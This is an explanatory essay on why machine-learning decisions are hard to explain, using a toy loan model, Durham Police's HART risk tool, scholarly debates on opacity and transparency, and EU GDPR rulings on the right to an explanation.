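# Can algorithmic decisions be explained with little human involvement, and why is explaining machine learning so hard?

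## How a learned model decides, and what makes it opaque

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of software to make a decision about a person, or to advise the official who makes it. Banks use it to assess loan applications, employers use it to assess job applications, and police forces and courts use it in decisions about custody, bail and sentencing. Many newer systems use machine learning, in which a computer derives the decision rule from records of past cases instead of following one that a person wrote. Often even the system's builders cannot understand the resulting rule. Explainable AI is the branch of research that tries to give reasons for these systems' outputs. Researchers disagree about how much of this work software can do without people.

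### Training and scoring

An ordinary program follows instructions that a person wrote. A lender could write one that refuses anyone who earns less than a set amount. If a refused applicant asked why, the lender could point to that rule in the code and to the manager who asked for it.

In machine learning, an algorithm finds the decision rule instead of a person writing it. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) describes the designers' part in this. They choose the inputs (the facts that describe each case), the possible outcomes, and a general family of rules, such as weighted sums or decision trees. Then they give a learning algorithm a large set of past cases with known outcomes. The algorithm searches the family for the rule that best fits those outcomes, and that rule is the trained model.

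Many models that give a yes or a no calculate a score for the new case, then compare it with a cut-off. Developers measure how often a model errs by running it on cases that they kept out of the training. The error rate they measure is a guide to future errors only if future cases come from the same kind of population.

Suppose a lender records whether each past borrower had a low income and whether they had a short credit history. The learning algorithm works out how often each kind of borrower defaulted (failed to repay). The lender then uses those rates to predict each new applicant's chance of default, and refuses anyone whose predicted chance is 40% or higher.

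| Applicant | Predicted chance of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither low income nor short history | 10% | Accept |
| Low income only | 30% | Accept |
| Short history only | 20% | Accept |
| Both | 70% | Refuse |

One applicant, who has both a low income and a short history, asks for a loan, and the lender refuses.

Even this tiny model's decisions are open to dispute. The lender chooses the cut-off. At 25%, it would also turn away people whose only risk factor is a low income, so it would make fewer bad loans but refuse more people who would have repaid. The 70% risk of default describes a group, and three in ten people like the applicant would repay. The model also doesn't explain why people default. It relies on correlations, as Scantamburlo and colleagues stress that all such classifiers do, and a short credit history may be correlated with default without causing it.

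The two facts also interact. Low income alone raises the prediction by 20 points and short history alone by 10, but together they raise it by 60. Neither alone would have led to a refusal, so it is not obvious which was "the reason". The lender could reply that the algorithm returned a no, which Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, compare to telling a child "because I said so".

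### A model at real scale

The Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) is a model too large to write out as a table on one page. Durham Constabulary, a police force in the north-east of England, developed it with the University of Cambridge to advise custody officers. HART predicted whether people under arrest would commit a serious new offence within two years (high risk), a lesser offence (moderate risk) or none (low risk). People in the moderate group could enter a rehabilitation programme called Checkpoint instead of being prosecuted.

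HART was a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, and it had 509 of them. A decision tree is a chain of if-then questions (is the suspect under 30? has there been a violent offence before?) that ends in a forecast, and anyone can follow a single tree from top to bottom. The learning algorithm grew each tree from a random sample of the training cases and a random selection of the inputs. Each tree cast one vote, and the forecast with the most votes won. The training cases were about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012, each with 34 inputs, mostly about criminal history but also age, gender and two kinds of postcode information.

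Scantamburlo and colleagues put the number of decision points in HART's forest at nearly 4.5 million. HART's own team put it at over 4.2 million in a summary of *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018). On either figure, the average tree has more than 8,000 decision points. Because the trees vote, an explainer cannot pick out one tree as the one that determined the result.

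Critics worried that Durham Police's model would give people from poor districts worse scores because of their postcodes. BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* reported the developers' reply that a postcode has no direct effect on the result, since it counts only in combination with all the other predictors, in thousands of different ways. That may well be true, but it also means that nobody can tell from reading the model how much the postcode counted for a given suspect.

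The human choices that shaped the forecasts are easier to state. Senior officers decided before training that calling a dangerous person safe was a worse mistake than calling a safe person dangerous, and the developers set the model to make roughly two over-cautious errors for each dangerous one. Tested on 14,882 custody events from 2013, HART was right 62.8% of the time. Scantamburlo and colleagues calculate that guessing at random in proportion to the real outcomes would have been right 41% of the time. Of the people who went on to commit a serious offence, HART had placed about 53% in the high-risk group.

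*Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reported a later, less favourable comparison, in which HART was right 53.8% of the time in live use and custody officers judging unaided were right 52.2% of the time. The campaign group Fair Trials likened HART's result to flipping a coin. That comparison is unfair because HART's forecast had three possible answers, but the gain over the officers was certainly small. Durham stopped using HART in September 2020, citing the resources needed to keep refining it and oversee it properly. By then it had assessed about 12,200 people, according to Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*. The group could not establish whether those people had ever learned that an algorithm was involved.

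### Where opacity comes from

A decision system is opaque when people who need to know the reasons for a decision cannot find them out or understand them. *How the machine ‘thinks’* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity, and much of the later literature adopts this distinction. It is useful mainly because each form needs a different solution.

One form of opacity is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The standard example is COMPAS, an American risk tool whose maker treats its calculations as proprietary. A Wisconsin court used a COMPAS score in sentencing Eric Loomis, who argued that he could not check the score's accuracy without knowing how the tool weighed the factors. Oswald, a legal scholar, and Urwin, Durham's head of criminal justice, told a parliamentary inquiry in 2017 that the state's supreme court rejected this argument because Loomis could at least dispute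 the resulting scores. Disclosure removes this kind of opacity, whether the owner volunteers it or a court, regulator or purchase contract requires it.

Burrell's next form of opacity is lack of technical skill. Most people cannot read computer code, so they learn nothing when it is published. Education would help, but slowly. Relying on experts is quicker, and Oswald and Urwin recommend that any police force using an algorithmic tool have a data scientist ready to explain and justify it, much as a forensic pathologist explains an autopsy.

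The remaining form of opacity would persist even after both remedies. Burrell attributes it to a mismatch between machine learning's optimisation over very many dimensions at once and the scale on which humans reason. Each input is a dimension, and the loan model has two, so its table has four rows. If HART's 34 inputs were all yes-or-no facts, the same kind of table would need 2³⁴ rows, or about 17 billion. Most of the inputs are counts and ages, so the true number is far higher. Even an expert with full access and years of training cannot hold that many rows in mind. HART's team similarly conceded that the details could be made public but would take a huge amount of time and effort to understand.

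Disclosure and schooling cannot fix this mismatch. Either the builders choose a readable model, which is simple enough that its own rules serve as the explanation, or someone applies a separate method to the finished model to produce an after-the-fact explanation.

### Algorithm, code and run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a system that a competent engineer might still lack, even with access to every file. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with the actual data and machine.

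The loan model's algorithm is the four-row table and the 40% cut-off. If the programmer wrote the code so that a blank credit-history field counts as a short history, this won't appear in the table, and only someone who understands the code will find it. If the table and the code are both correct but a clerk dropped a digit from the applicant's income, only a record of that run would reveal the mistake.

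Creel describes cosmologists who ran the same calculation through two standard software packages and found coding errors that their field had not noticed. Cosmic rays can also flip stored bits in balloon-borne telescopes, and reading the program won't reveal it. In an example closer to HART, Creel points out that a defendant could study a risk tool's algorithm and code without discovering that the arrest records fed into it were racially skewed.

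An institution can therefore be open in one respect and closed in another. In a neural network, a model built from layers of simple calculating units, an engineer can trace every unit's response to one input and still not know why the network classified that input as it did. Creel also notes that a learned system involves two algorithms, the one that does the learning and the one that it produces. A police force that announces it uses a random forest has named its learning method but revealed nothing about the 509 trees that method produced. HART's developers promised an audit trail showing how the system had arrived at any given decision. That is run transparency, and it is valuable if someone suspects a data error, but a suspect who asked for the reason behind a decision would get a very long answer, because the trail runs through 509 trees.

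### Why people want transparency

Algorithmic transparency means openness about what a decision system uses, how it works and that it is in use. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, collects the usual reasons for wanting it. One is that people trust decisions more when they come with a plausible explanation. This is the weakest reason, since an explanation can raise trust in a system that does not deserve it, and Vaassen cites work suggesting that transparency sometimes leads people to overestimate a system's reliability.

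Checking for error and bias is a better reason to want an explanation. Durham's postcode data included marketing profiles bought from the credit company Experian, with labels such as "Disconnected Youth" and "Low Income Workers", and critics could object to these profiles only once they knew they were among the inputs. People also need to know something about a decision to contest it, because a refused applicant who cannot say where the process went wrong has little to put in a complaint.

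Vaassen gives another reason why opacity matters, which would hold even if a system were accurate, fair and trusted. He defines a system as opaque to someone to the extent that they are not in a position to grasp the causes of its outcomes. People who do not know those causes cannot act on them. A job candidate who learns that weak references led to the rejection can find better referees. The loan applicant who learns that a short history counted against them can build a longer one, and would then score 30% and get the loan. Without such knowledge, people cannot plan their lives around the decisions that affect them, and Vaassen thinks this damages their autonomy.

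Zerilli and colleagues, whom Vaassen answers, object that all this holds machines to a double standard, since we accept the verdicts of judges and committees without knowing how their brains work. Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* that the alternative to an algorithm is unaided human judgement, which they call inscrutable too, and which a meta-analysis of 31 studies generally found less accurate than the tools. The objection is strong against anyone who demands an account of every internal step. It is much weaker against Vaassen, who asks for causes at the level of "the references were unconvincing", which we do expect a committee to give.

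### Why not disclose everything?

de Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, begins from the position that everything should be open to everyone (the data, the model and the way officials use it) and then tests that position against four objections.

Privacy is the easiest concern to address. Training data consist of records about real people, and published datasets get reused for other purposes, so de Laat would give only oversight bodies access to the data.

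Perverse effects are a harder problem. People who know which indicators a model uses may "game" it by changing an indicator without changing what it is meant to indicate. Tax evaders who learn that large charitable donations attract inspectors, for example, will stop donating. De Laat contrasts this with hotel rankings, where disclosure does no such harm because an owner who learns that cleanliness counts will clean the rooms, which is what guests want. Predictive models can be gamed because their indicators merely correlate with the outcome. Disclosure can also stigmatise. If a published model counts race or religion as a sign of risk, everyone who reads it learns to see a whole racial or religious group as risky.

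The gaming objection conflicts with Vaassen's argument because people need the same information to plan as they do to game the system. An applicant who builds up a credit history over two years may have become a better borrower or may only look like one, and a model that relies on correlation cannot distinguish the two. How much gaming matters depends on how easily people can change the input. They cannot change their age and would find it hard to change their income, but they can easily stop paying for plane tickets in cash. Kent and colleagues accept that police forces may have legitimate reasons to keep some criteria confidential, but concede that this makes outside scrutiny harder.

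Companies also resist disclosing their models because they regard them as property and fear that rivals will copy them. De Laat is not very convinced by this argument, since open-source software firms survive even though they publish their code, but he doubts that most companies will change their minds. Public bodies often buy their models from these companies.

De Laat's last objection is that disclosure may achieve very little, because publishing a model that experts cannot interpret does not make it interpretable. He therefore asks for different models or for after-the-fact explanations, and he would put interpretability first even if that made the models somewhat less accurate.

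He concludes that oversight bodies should see everything, behind closed doors where necessary, but that the public normally should not. Anyone affected by a decision, he argues, should receive a full explanation of it, which reveals only a little to people hoping to game the next one. Under this arrangement, a refused applicant never sees the model and depends entirely on the person or system that writes the explanation.

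## The argument that explaining needs people

If a refused applicant depends entirely on whoever writes the explanation, it matters whether software could write it. What follows is a rough reconstruction of the argument that it could not. The argument combines claims that different authors make separately, so it would be unfair to attribute all of it to any one of them.

1. An explanation answers somebody's question in terms that the person can grasp.
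2. A learned model does not work in those terms.
3. So someone has to choose the question, supply the terms and check that the answer is true of the model.
4. Software cannot yet do these three things reliably alone.

Therefore, explaining a learned model's decisions without substantial human involvement is nearly impossible.

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) supports the first premise. Drawing on research into everyday explanation, it notes that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and that they want to hear only about the causes that mattered. Suppose the loan applicant asks why the lender refused them but accepted a neighbour whose income is just as low. The answer is the applicant's short credit history, since the neighbour has a long one. If the applicant asks instead why the lender accepted a cousin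 with an equally short history but a better income, the answer is the applicant's low income. Both answers are correct, and the lender's table doesn't determine which one the applicant needs.

The premise that models do not work in human terms isn't true of every learned model. The lender's model has two inputs with ordinary names, and anyone can read its four rows. The premise goes back to Burrell, who described a mismatch between machine learning and human reasoning. Scantamburlo and colleagues apply it to HART, which learned to classify suspects "without regard for human comprehension".

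Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, comes close to the third step when he argues that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable. The last premise is about the state of technology, so it can go out of date. In 2019, Robbins thought researchers had made little progress in explaining opaque models. Language models that answer follow-up questions in fluent prose have become common since then, so his assessment cannot settle whether the premise is true today.

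The conclusion is also stronger than the premises support. If software cannot yet do these jobs reliably alone, people must do some of the work for now. Whether their involvement is "substantial" depends on how much work there is and how often they have to repeat it.

### What counts as little involvement

People can be involved in three ways. During setup, they choose the inputs, the model and the explanation method once, before any decision is made. In case-by-case work, they explain individual decisions. In checking, they find out whether the explanations are true of the model and useful to their readers.

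This table gives invented hours for a hypothetical lender that refuses 100,000 applicants a year. It illustrates how differently the three kinds of work grow.

| Kind of work | What it might involve | Hours in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Setting-up | Staff design the model and its explanations | 2,000 |
| Case-by-case | An officer spends 15 minutes on every refusal | 25,000 |
| Checking | Staff spend an hour on one refusal in every hundred | 1,000 |

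If the claim is that explanations take work to set up, it is true but not very interesting, because all software needs people to design it. The 2,000 hours, spread over 100,000 refusals, come to 72 seconds per refusal.

If the claim is that people must work on every case, it is false for at least some models. American credit law requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, and *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) describes how lenders automate this. Lenders constrain the model so that raising a given input always pushes the score in the same direction. A program can then easily pick out the factors that counted against an applicant, so no officer needs to look at the file.

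The resulting reasons can still be poor. Selbst and Barocas discuss a lender that awards points for eight factors and refuses an applicant who falls one point short. Perhaps no four of those factors were the "principal reasons". The applicant would learn much more from being told the eight factors, that each carried points, and that the total was one point too low. A program could send that message too, but someone has to notice that a letter listing four principal reasons is unhelpful.

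This makes checking the most contested of the three. A careless officer gets some letters wrong, whereas a faulty program can make the same mistake in every letter it sends. Spending an hour on one refusal in a hundred might be enough, but the people checking could miss the fault altogether if they don't know what to look for.

### Complicated rules and strange rules

Selbst and Barocas argue that two properties make learned models hard to explain. A model is inscrutable when its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that people cannot follow them. It is nonintuitive when people can follow the rules but cannot see why they should hold.

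How inscrutable a model is depends partly on its mathematics. A model is easier to follow if it is linear (equal steps in an input produce equal steps in the output), if its output never changes direction or jumps suddenly as an input rises, and if it has few inputs. Selbst and Barocas borrow a test from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who asks whether a person could run the model in their head. The lender's model is not linear, because its two inputs interact, but it has only four rows and passes the test easily, while HART fails.

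A model's rules can be simple and still baffle people. Selbst and Barocas quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagines marketers using the fruit someone eats at breakfast to choose which shoes to advertise to them. The rule is short and clear, but nobody could sensibly explain why it works. Selbst and Barocas avoid the word "counterintuitive" because people have no intuition about fruit and shoes for the rule to contradict.

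Selbst and Barocas doubt that lenders could avoid the problem by using only causes, not correlations. The causes of human behaviour can be as complicated and surprising as any correlation, and a careful experiment can turn up a cause that makes no more sense to us than the breakfast fruit.

A program can deal with inscrutability by describing a rule accurately, but someone still has to decide whether the rule is a good basis for refusing loans. Selbst and Barocas think that people usually do this by intuition without admitting it. Intuition works for obvious cases, such as a rule that penalises applicants for their race. It fails on true patterns that nobody would have guessed, and finding those is a large part of what makes machine learning valuable. Reading the rules is also an unreliable way to detect discrimination, because a rule that looks neutral may disadvantage one group and a rule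 that looks suspicious may have a good justification.

Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how they built the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. This adds to the setup work, but it gives outsiders a record to check. Their argument is mostly about whether a decision is justified, though, and it leaves open whether software could describe the rule behind a decision without human help.

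### Robbins's catch

Robbins argues that explanations keep people in control of a decision by letting them accept, disregard, challenge or overrule it. On this view, the explanation of a loan decision is mainly for the loan officer. An applicant who learns that their debts were too high for their income cannot tell whether the ratio was bad enough to justify a refusal.

Robbins then imagines a loan algorithm that gives reasons for its decisions. It refuses one applicant for being short and living in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. It accepts another for having low debts relative to their savings and a high income relative to their rent. A loan officer should reject the first decision and can accept the second, but only because the officer already knows which considerations are acceptable. If the lender knows that, Robbins argues, it could write those considerations into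 an ordinary program and would not need machine learning.

The catch is weaker than it looks, because knowing which considerations are acceptable is different from knowing how much weight to give them. The lender in our example may be sure that income and credit history are fair grounds for a decision without knowing that together they mean a 70% risk of default, a figure it learned from its records. Robbins allows that a model might reveal a new consideration, such as an eye colour that indicates a disease, but he says that once researchers have confirmed it, they can program it in by hand. Programming in the weights by hand would mean copying out the learned model.

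The only part of the argument that holds is that people must supply the standard of acceptability. They may only have to do this once, by excluding height and neighbourhood from the inputs, though someone should then check that no other input is a proxy for either.

Robbins concludes that lenders should not use machine learning for decisions that call for an explanation, not that they need more people to explain their models. He would keep machine learning for other tasks, such as flagging suspicious card payments or picking out moles that need a biopsy. He mentions a mole classifier that performs badly on dark skin. The classifier does not base its classifications on skin colour, so explaining any one of them would not reveal the problem. People would find it only by comparing error rates across groups of patients.

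### Are some decisions beyond explanation?

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the broader claim that for some decisions of advanced AI systems, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. A complete account of a decision that depended on millions of interacting numbers would be too long for anyone to take in, and a shorter account would leave something out.

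Yampolskiy's claim supports the premise that models do not work in human terms, but it gives little support to the conclusion that explaining needs people. If no explanation is both comprehensible and fully accurate, a human expert cannot write one either. The claim is also a problem only for people who demand complete accuracy, and a refused applicant rarely wants to know everything that affected the result.

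Babic and Cohen (2023) would give up on explanation sooner. They call explainable AI "fool's gold" and would rather confront the trade-offs of using opaque models directly. That is reasonable advice for a regulator deciding whether to allow a model, but it leaves the applicant without an explanation.

### Why opacity might not prevent explanation

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues that no system is wholly inscrutable. People build a system for a purpose and must have some reason to think it will serve that purpose. Others can examine that reasoning, and they can also study the system's inputs, outputs and effects on people. Kroll gives the example of a credit model that learns to favour well-dressed borrowers. Good clothes may be correlated with income, but they don't make anyone creditworthy, and a proper investigation should lead the lender to reject the model.

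Kroll concedes that not every existing system is understandable, because developers often apply learning methods to data without thinking about what the result should capture. He regards this as a choice, perhaps a lazy one, and calls it malpractice. Companies also have their own motives for secrecy, and *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) treats the fear that applicants will game a disclosed system as largely an excuse, since disclosure is likely to help them do so only in limited circumstances.

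Kroll rebuts the idea that opacity is inevitable, but his approach requires more human work, because developers have to state their assumptions and others have to test the system in the real world. He is also sceptical about explaining individual decisions, which he thinks can produce "just-so" stories that lend credibility to a bad model. A suspect whom HART labelled high-risk could learn from Kroll's kind of inquiry that senior officers preferred over-cautious errors, but would still not know the reason for their own label.

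In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, the sociologist Esposito (2023) treats explaining as a form of communication. When a colleague explains a decision, we get a reformulation that helps us make sense of what they did, without access to their thoughts or neurons. The explanation succeeds if we understand enough to respond, object or take the conversation further. A machine could do the same while its workings stay obscure. If Esposito is right, it doesn't matter much that a model fails to work in human terms, because human brains don't work in those terms either.

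Her account explains how a machine could take part in the conversation, but its test of success is too easy to pass. Suppose another lender's model refuses a young applicant because of their age, and the letter gives a short credit history as the reason. The applicant can understand this, object to it and ask for more detail, and still waste two years building up a history that makes no difference. An explanation that people will act on has to be faithful, meaning true of what the model did, as well as understandable.

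Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* partly answers this worry. He distinguishes three aims for an explanation: being complete, being faithful to how the system computes its results, and being understandable to the person affected. These aims conflict, and he defends researchers who put understanding first. In many cases, he argues, people can judge whether a decision was justified if the explanation resembles the way we explain human actions, by beliefs and goals, and tracks how the system behaves.

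The second feature would expose the misleading letter. If short histories were really the problem, a young applicant with a longer history would do better, and a program could test thousands of such cases without help. But young people usually have short histories, so the test works only if it includes applicants who are young or have a short history, but not both. A person has to think of including them and decide how many mismatches are tolerable.

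Zerilli is more optimistic than Scantamburlo and colleagues about models like HART. He counts random forests as intelligible because an expert can inspect them piece by piece, though nobody could understand a whole one at once. Scantamburlo and colleagues think a person can't feasibly search millions of decision points for an explanation. Both views can be right, because being able to inspect any part of a forest is little help to someone who doesn't know which parts matter. Zerilli puts neural networks in his least accessible class, along with human beings.

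### Are human deciders any clearer?

Zerilli and colleagues base their charge of a double standard on a comparison between neural networks and people. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a thing's behaviour by its physics, by its design, or by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night, we accept that she is saving for a house as an explanation, without needing a scan of her brain. Courts and public offices give the same kind of reasons. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that explanations of algorithms should aim to do so too, for instance by stating how much each factor counted or what would have changed the result.

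They support the comparison with evidence about how people decide:

- People can hold prejudices without knowing it. One review found that damaging publicity about a case affects judges and jurors in similar ways, although most try hard to be impartial.
- Recent events weigh more heavily than older ones, and people see correlations where there are none.
- Limits on short-term memory mean that people cannot handle more than three or four relationships at once.
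- A judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may search for a precedent to justify it, and higher courts seldom overturn a judge's view of whether a witness was credible.

They also quote a researcher who says that loan officers base their decisions largely on the first few seconds and on how much they like the applicant.

This evidence shows that the reasons people give can differ from the causes of their decisions, but it doesn't measure whether a loan officer is more or less opaque than a particular model. The finding about memory suggests a difference between them. If an officer can weigh only three or four things at a time, a short explanation may cover most of what the officer consciously considered, while an explanation of HART of the same length would omit nearly all of the model.

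The public seems to apply a double standard. In three experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues (2022), people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, the researchers suspect this is because we wrongly believe we understand how other people decide.

Even if human decisions are opaque too, it may still be reasonable to demand more transparency from algorithms. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill breaks the argument against this demand into two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human deciders, and if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. He rejects the second. One can accept that judges are opaque and still want better from machines, or from both. Vaassen's argument from autonomy avoids the double standard because it applies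 to human deciders too. Zerilli and colleagues themselves accept that a higher standard would probably be justified for AI that was significantly more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

Another, practical reason to ask more of machines is that engineers can inspect and change them. In 2018 a Boeing 737 Max operated by Lion Air crashed, killing all 189 people on board, after a faulty sensor led its automatic stability system to push the nose down. In Dennett's terms, the system "believed" that the nose was too high. That description is fair, but investigators also needed to know that the design relied on a single sensor. A lending program that counts a blank field as a short credit history has the same kind of design fault. Nobody can inspect a loan officer's brain for such a fault or redesign it.

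Explanations by belief and desire can also fail when a model's inputs have no everyday meaning. A network that classifies photographs may rely on a combination of pixel values that we have no word for, and it is unclear what "belief" this would correspond to. The problem is less serious for loans because, as Selbst and Barocas point out, credit models mostly use inputs chosen by experts, such as length of employment.

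Another difference is that people's later choices tend to fit the reasons they have given. In one set of experiments, people picked the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to justify their choice. Most did not notice, and they gave sincere reasons for a choice they had not made. Philosophers have cited this result to argue that people are as opaque as neural networks. But when the same people chose again later, they tended to pick the face they had defended. In a similar experiment on policy statements, the change of view was still present a week later, especially among people who had argued for it.

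Giving a reason for a decision can commit a person to that reason, even if it wasn't what originally caused the decision. A loan officer who cites a short credit history for refusing a loan will feel some pressure to treat the next applicant with a short history the same way, and colleagues will object if the officer doesn't. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) argues that algorithms lack this restraint, because they don't use the explanations that other software generates for their decisions.

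People and models do differ here, but the difference doesn't always favour people. If a loan officer gives a reason today but only starts applying it next week, that doesn't help the applicant who was refused today. A fixed model also treats identical applicants identically, with no need for a commitment. Problems arise when the explanation doesn't match the model, because a program that cites a short credit history doesn't make the model give any weight to short histories. The lender's staff can correct the letter or the model, provided that they are responsible for both. An article on the legal site Verfassungsblog similarly argues that public agencies' AI-supported decisions should meet the existing human standard of explanation, so that the agency stays fully responsible and people can question it in ordinary language.

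## Settling what has to be explained, and to whom

A loan applicant who asks "why was I refused?" may want to know which facts the lender's model used, or what to change before applying again. Or they may suspect that the rule is unfair, or that a clerk entered their income incorrectly.

| Question | Answer in the applicant's case | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts counted? | Low income and a short credit history, which together put the predicted risk of default at 70% | The model |
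| What would have changed the result? | A longer history (predicted risk 30%) or a higher income (20%), as the cut-off is 40% | The model, run on altered facts |
| Is the rule justified? | It depends on whether past borrowers are a fair guide and whether 40% is a reasonable limit | The lender's records, its reasons for choosing the rule, and the law |
| Did the lender apply the rule correctly? | Yes, if the facts on file are true and the code does what its authors intended | The applicant's file and the record of the run |

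Software can answer the first two questions from the model alone. The other two need evidence from outside the model, and the question about justification also needs a person to judge what is reasonable.

The applicant mostly needs to know which facts counted and what would have changed the result. They can also help check whether the lender applied the rule correctly, because they know their own income and may be the only person who would notice a missing digit. A loan officer who can overrule the model needs to know which facts counted to see what the model left out. For example, the applicant may be starting a better-paid job next month, which matters only because income was one of the inputs.

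If a lender tells a rejected applicant "Your credit history is too short," the applicant has something to work on. That explanation is almost no use to an auditor, who needs error rates and thousands of decisions to compare in order to judge whether the lender's rule is justified. A judge who hears the applicant's complaint has to decide whether the rule was lawful and whether the lender applied it correctly to this person, and may also have to decide whether the explanation was good enough.

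### How a decision was reached and why it is correct

Legal scholars distinguish explaining a decision from justifying it. In *The Case Against Explainability*, an explanation identifies the main factors that led to a decision, while a justification also gives reasons why the decision was right and just.

A person can know everything about how a model works and still not know whether its decisions are correct. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues described an algorithm that allocated resources to patients in an American healthcare system. It predicted each patient's medical costs and treated high costs as a sign of great need. But black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same predicted costs, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Knowing how it calculated the costs isn't enough to judge whether it allocated the resources correctly. Someone also has to decide whether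 the resources should go to the sickest patients or, for example, to those who would benefit most.

Some philosophers conclude that we should ask for justifications instead of accounts of how a model works. They argue that learned models rely heavily on proxies, so a true account of a decision names the proxies and leaves the reader to work out what they stand for. They imagine a second program that generates a justification for the decision based on the merits of the case, even if the first program reached the decision in some other way. A doctor who disagreed with a recommended treatment could then learn what she had overlooked about the patient, which a list of the model's inputs might not show her.

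This is a good argument for giving the doctor a justification, but it works less well for the people affected by a decision. Suppose a lender's model in effect refused people from one district if their predicted risk was above 25%, and everyone else only if it was above 40%. An applicant from that district with a predicted risk of 30% is refused, and the second program's explanation is that a cautious lender doesn't take risks above 25%. That is a reasonable ground for refusing a loan, but it isn't why this applicant was refused, since someone from any other district with the same predicted risk would have got the loan.

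The philosophers reply that reading the model would not reliably reveal such unfairness either, and that regular audits could find it by comparing the justifications given in different cases. They are probably right about audits, but until an auditor notices the pattern, the applicant has a letter that hides the grounds for a complaint. An applicant needs a faithful account of how the lender reached the decision, and a justification can only supplement it.

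### When European law requires an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract. Article 15 lets people subject to such automated decisions demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

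The duty to explain therefore depends on a decision having little human involvement. This gives companies a reason to put a person somewhere in the process, even if that person does nothing useful. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that most uses of AI probably fall outside the rules on solely automated decisions, and that the public may learn very little about them. The title refers to using phrases like "human in the loop" to make a system sound safer than it is.

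Two sets of rulings in 2023 narrowed this escape route. One concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores and supplies them to other firms. Such an agency could say that the bank makes the decision, while the bank could say that a person made it, and usually couldn't explain the score anyway. But according to a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a score is itself an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. If the lender in our example bought its 70% figure from an agency and relied on it heavily, the agency would owe the applicant an explanation.

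The other rulings came from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which had to assess the human review. Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud, and the drivers argued that no one had meaningfully reviewed the flags. Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that the court sided with three of the four. Nobody had heard their side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the software's result. In related cases, drivers asked how Uber and the Indian ride-hailing company Ola used their data, including for matching, pricing and ratings. The court ordered both companies to hand over specified personal data and meaningful information about some of their automated systems.

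Under the court's reasoning, a loan officer who sees only the word "refuse" and a button marked "confirm" has only token involvement in the decision. To make the review meaningful, the lender would have to tell the officer what the model based its result on. Adding a reviewer may release the lender from having to explain the decision to the applicant under the GDPR, but only if the lender explains it to the reviewer instead.

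Even a well-informed reviewer may not improve the decisions. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, and the combination did worse where the AI alone was better than people. This is evidence against using human review to raise accuracy, but weaker evidence against using it to give a driver a hearing, which the Amsterdam court also cared about.

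### What the explanation must contain

The leading case on what an explanation must contain began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. The refusal was based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet for meaningful information about the logic involved, but the company withheld some of it, saying its algorithm was a trade secret.

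An Austrian court ruled, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not providing meaningful information, or at least by not giving adequate reasons why it couldn't. When the customer tried to have this decision enforced, the enforcement court did not know what the company had to do, so it asked the Court of Justice.

The Court of Justice of the EU answered on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The person must also be able to understand the decision well enough to challenge it. Because the description must cover what was actually applied, a program that merely composed a good argument for the refusal would not satisfy this requirement.

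Sending the customer the algorithm is not enough, since the Court does not consider an algorithm a concise and intelligible explanation. Arthur Cox adds that a detailed description of every step would fail for the same reason. De Laat raised the same objection to publishing models. The Court suggested that a company might instead tell customers how far changes in their data would have changed the result. The company may also have to show customers its credit profile of them.

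Our lender could comply with a short letter, which a program could fill in without human help. The letter would say that the model used the applicant's income and length of credit history, that from these it predicted a risk of 70%, above the limit of 40%, and that either a higher income or a longer history would have brought the risk below the limit.

With more inputs, a person has to choose which changes the letter mentions. A model with 34 inputs may have thousands of combinations of changes that would reverse a refusal, and a program can search for them. An applicant may find "if you earned €40 more a month" very useful, but "if you were ten years older" is no use. The judgment does not specify which changes a company should mention, or even require this form of explanation. A lender could make this choice once, by telling the program which inputs applicants can realistically change.

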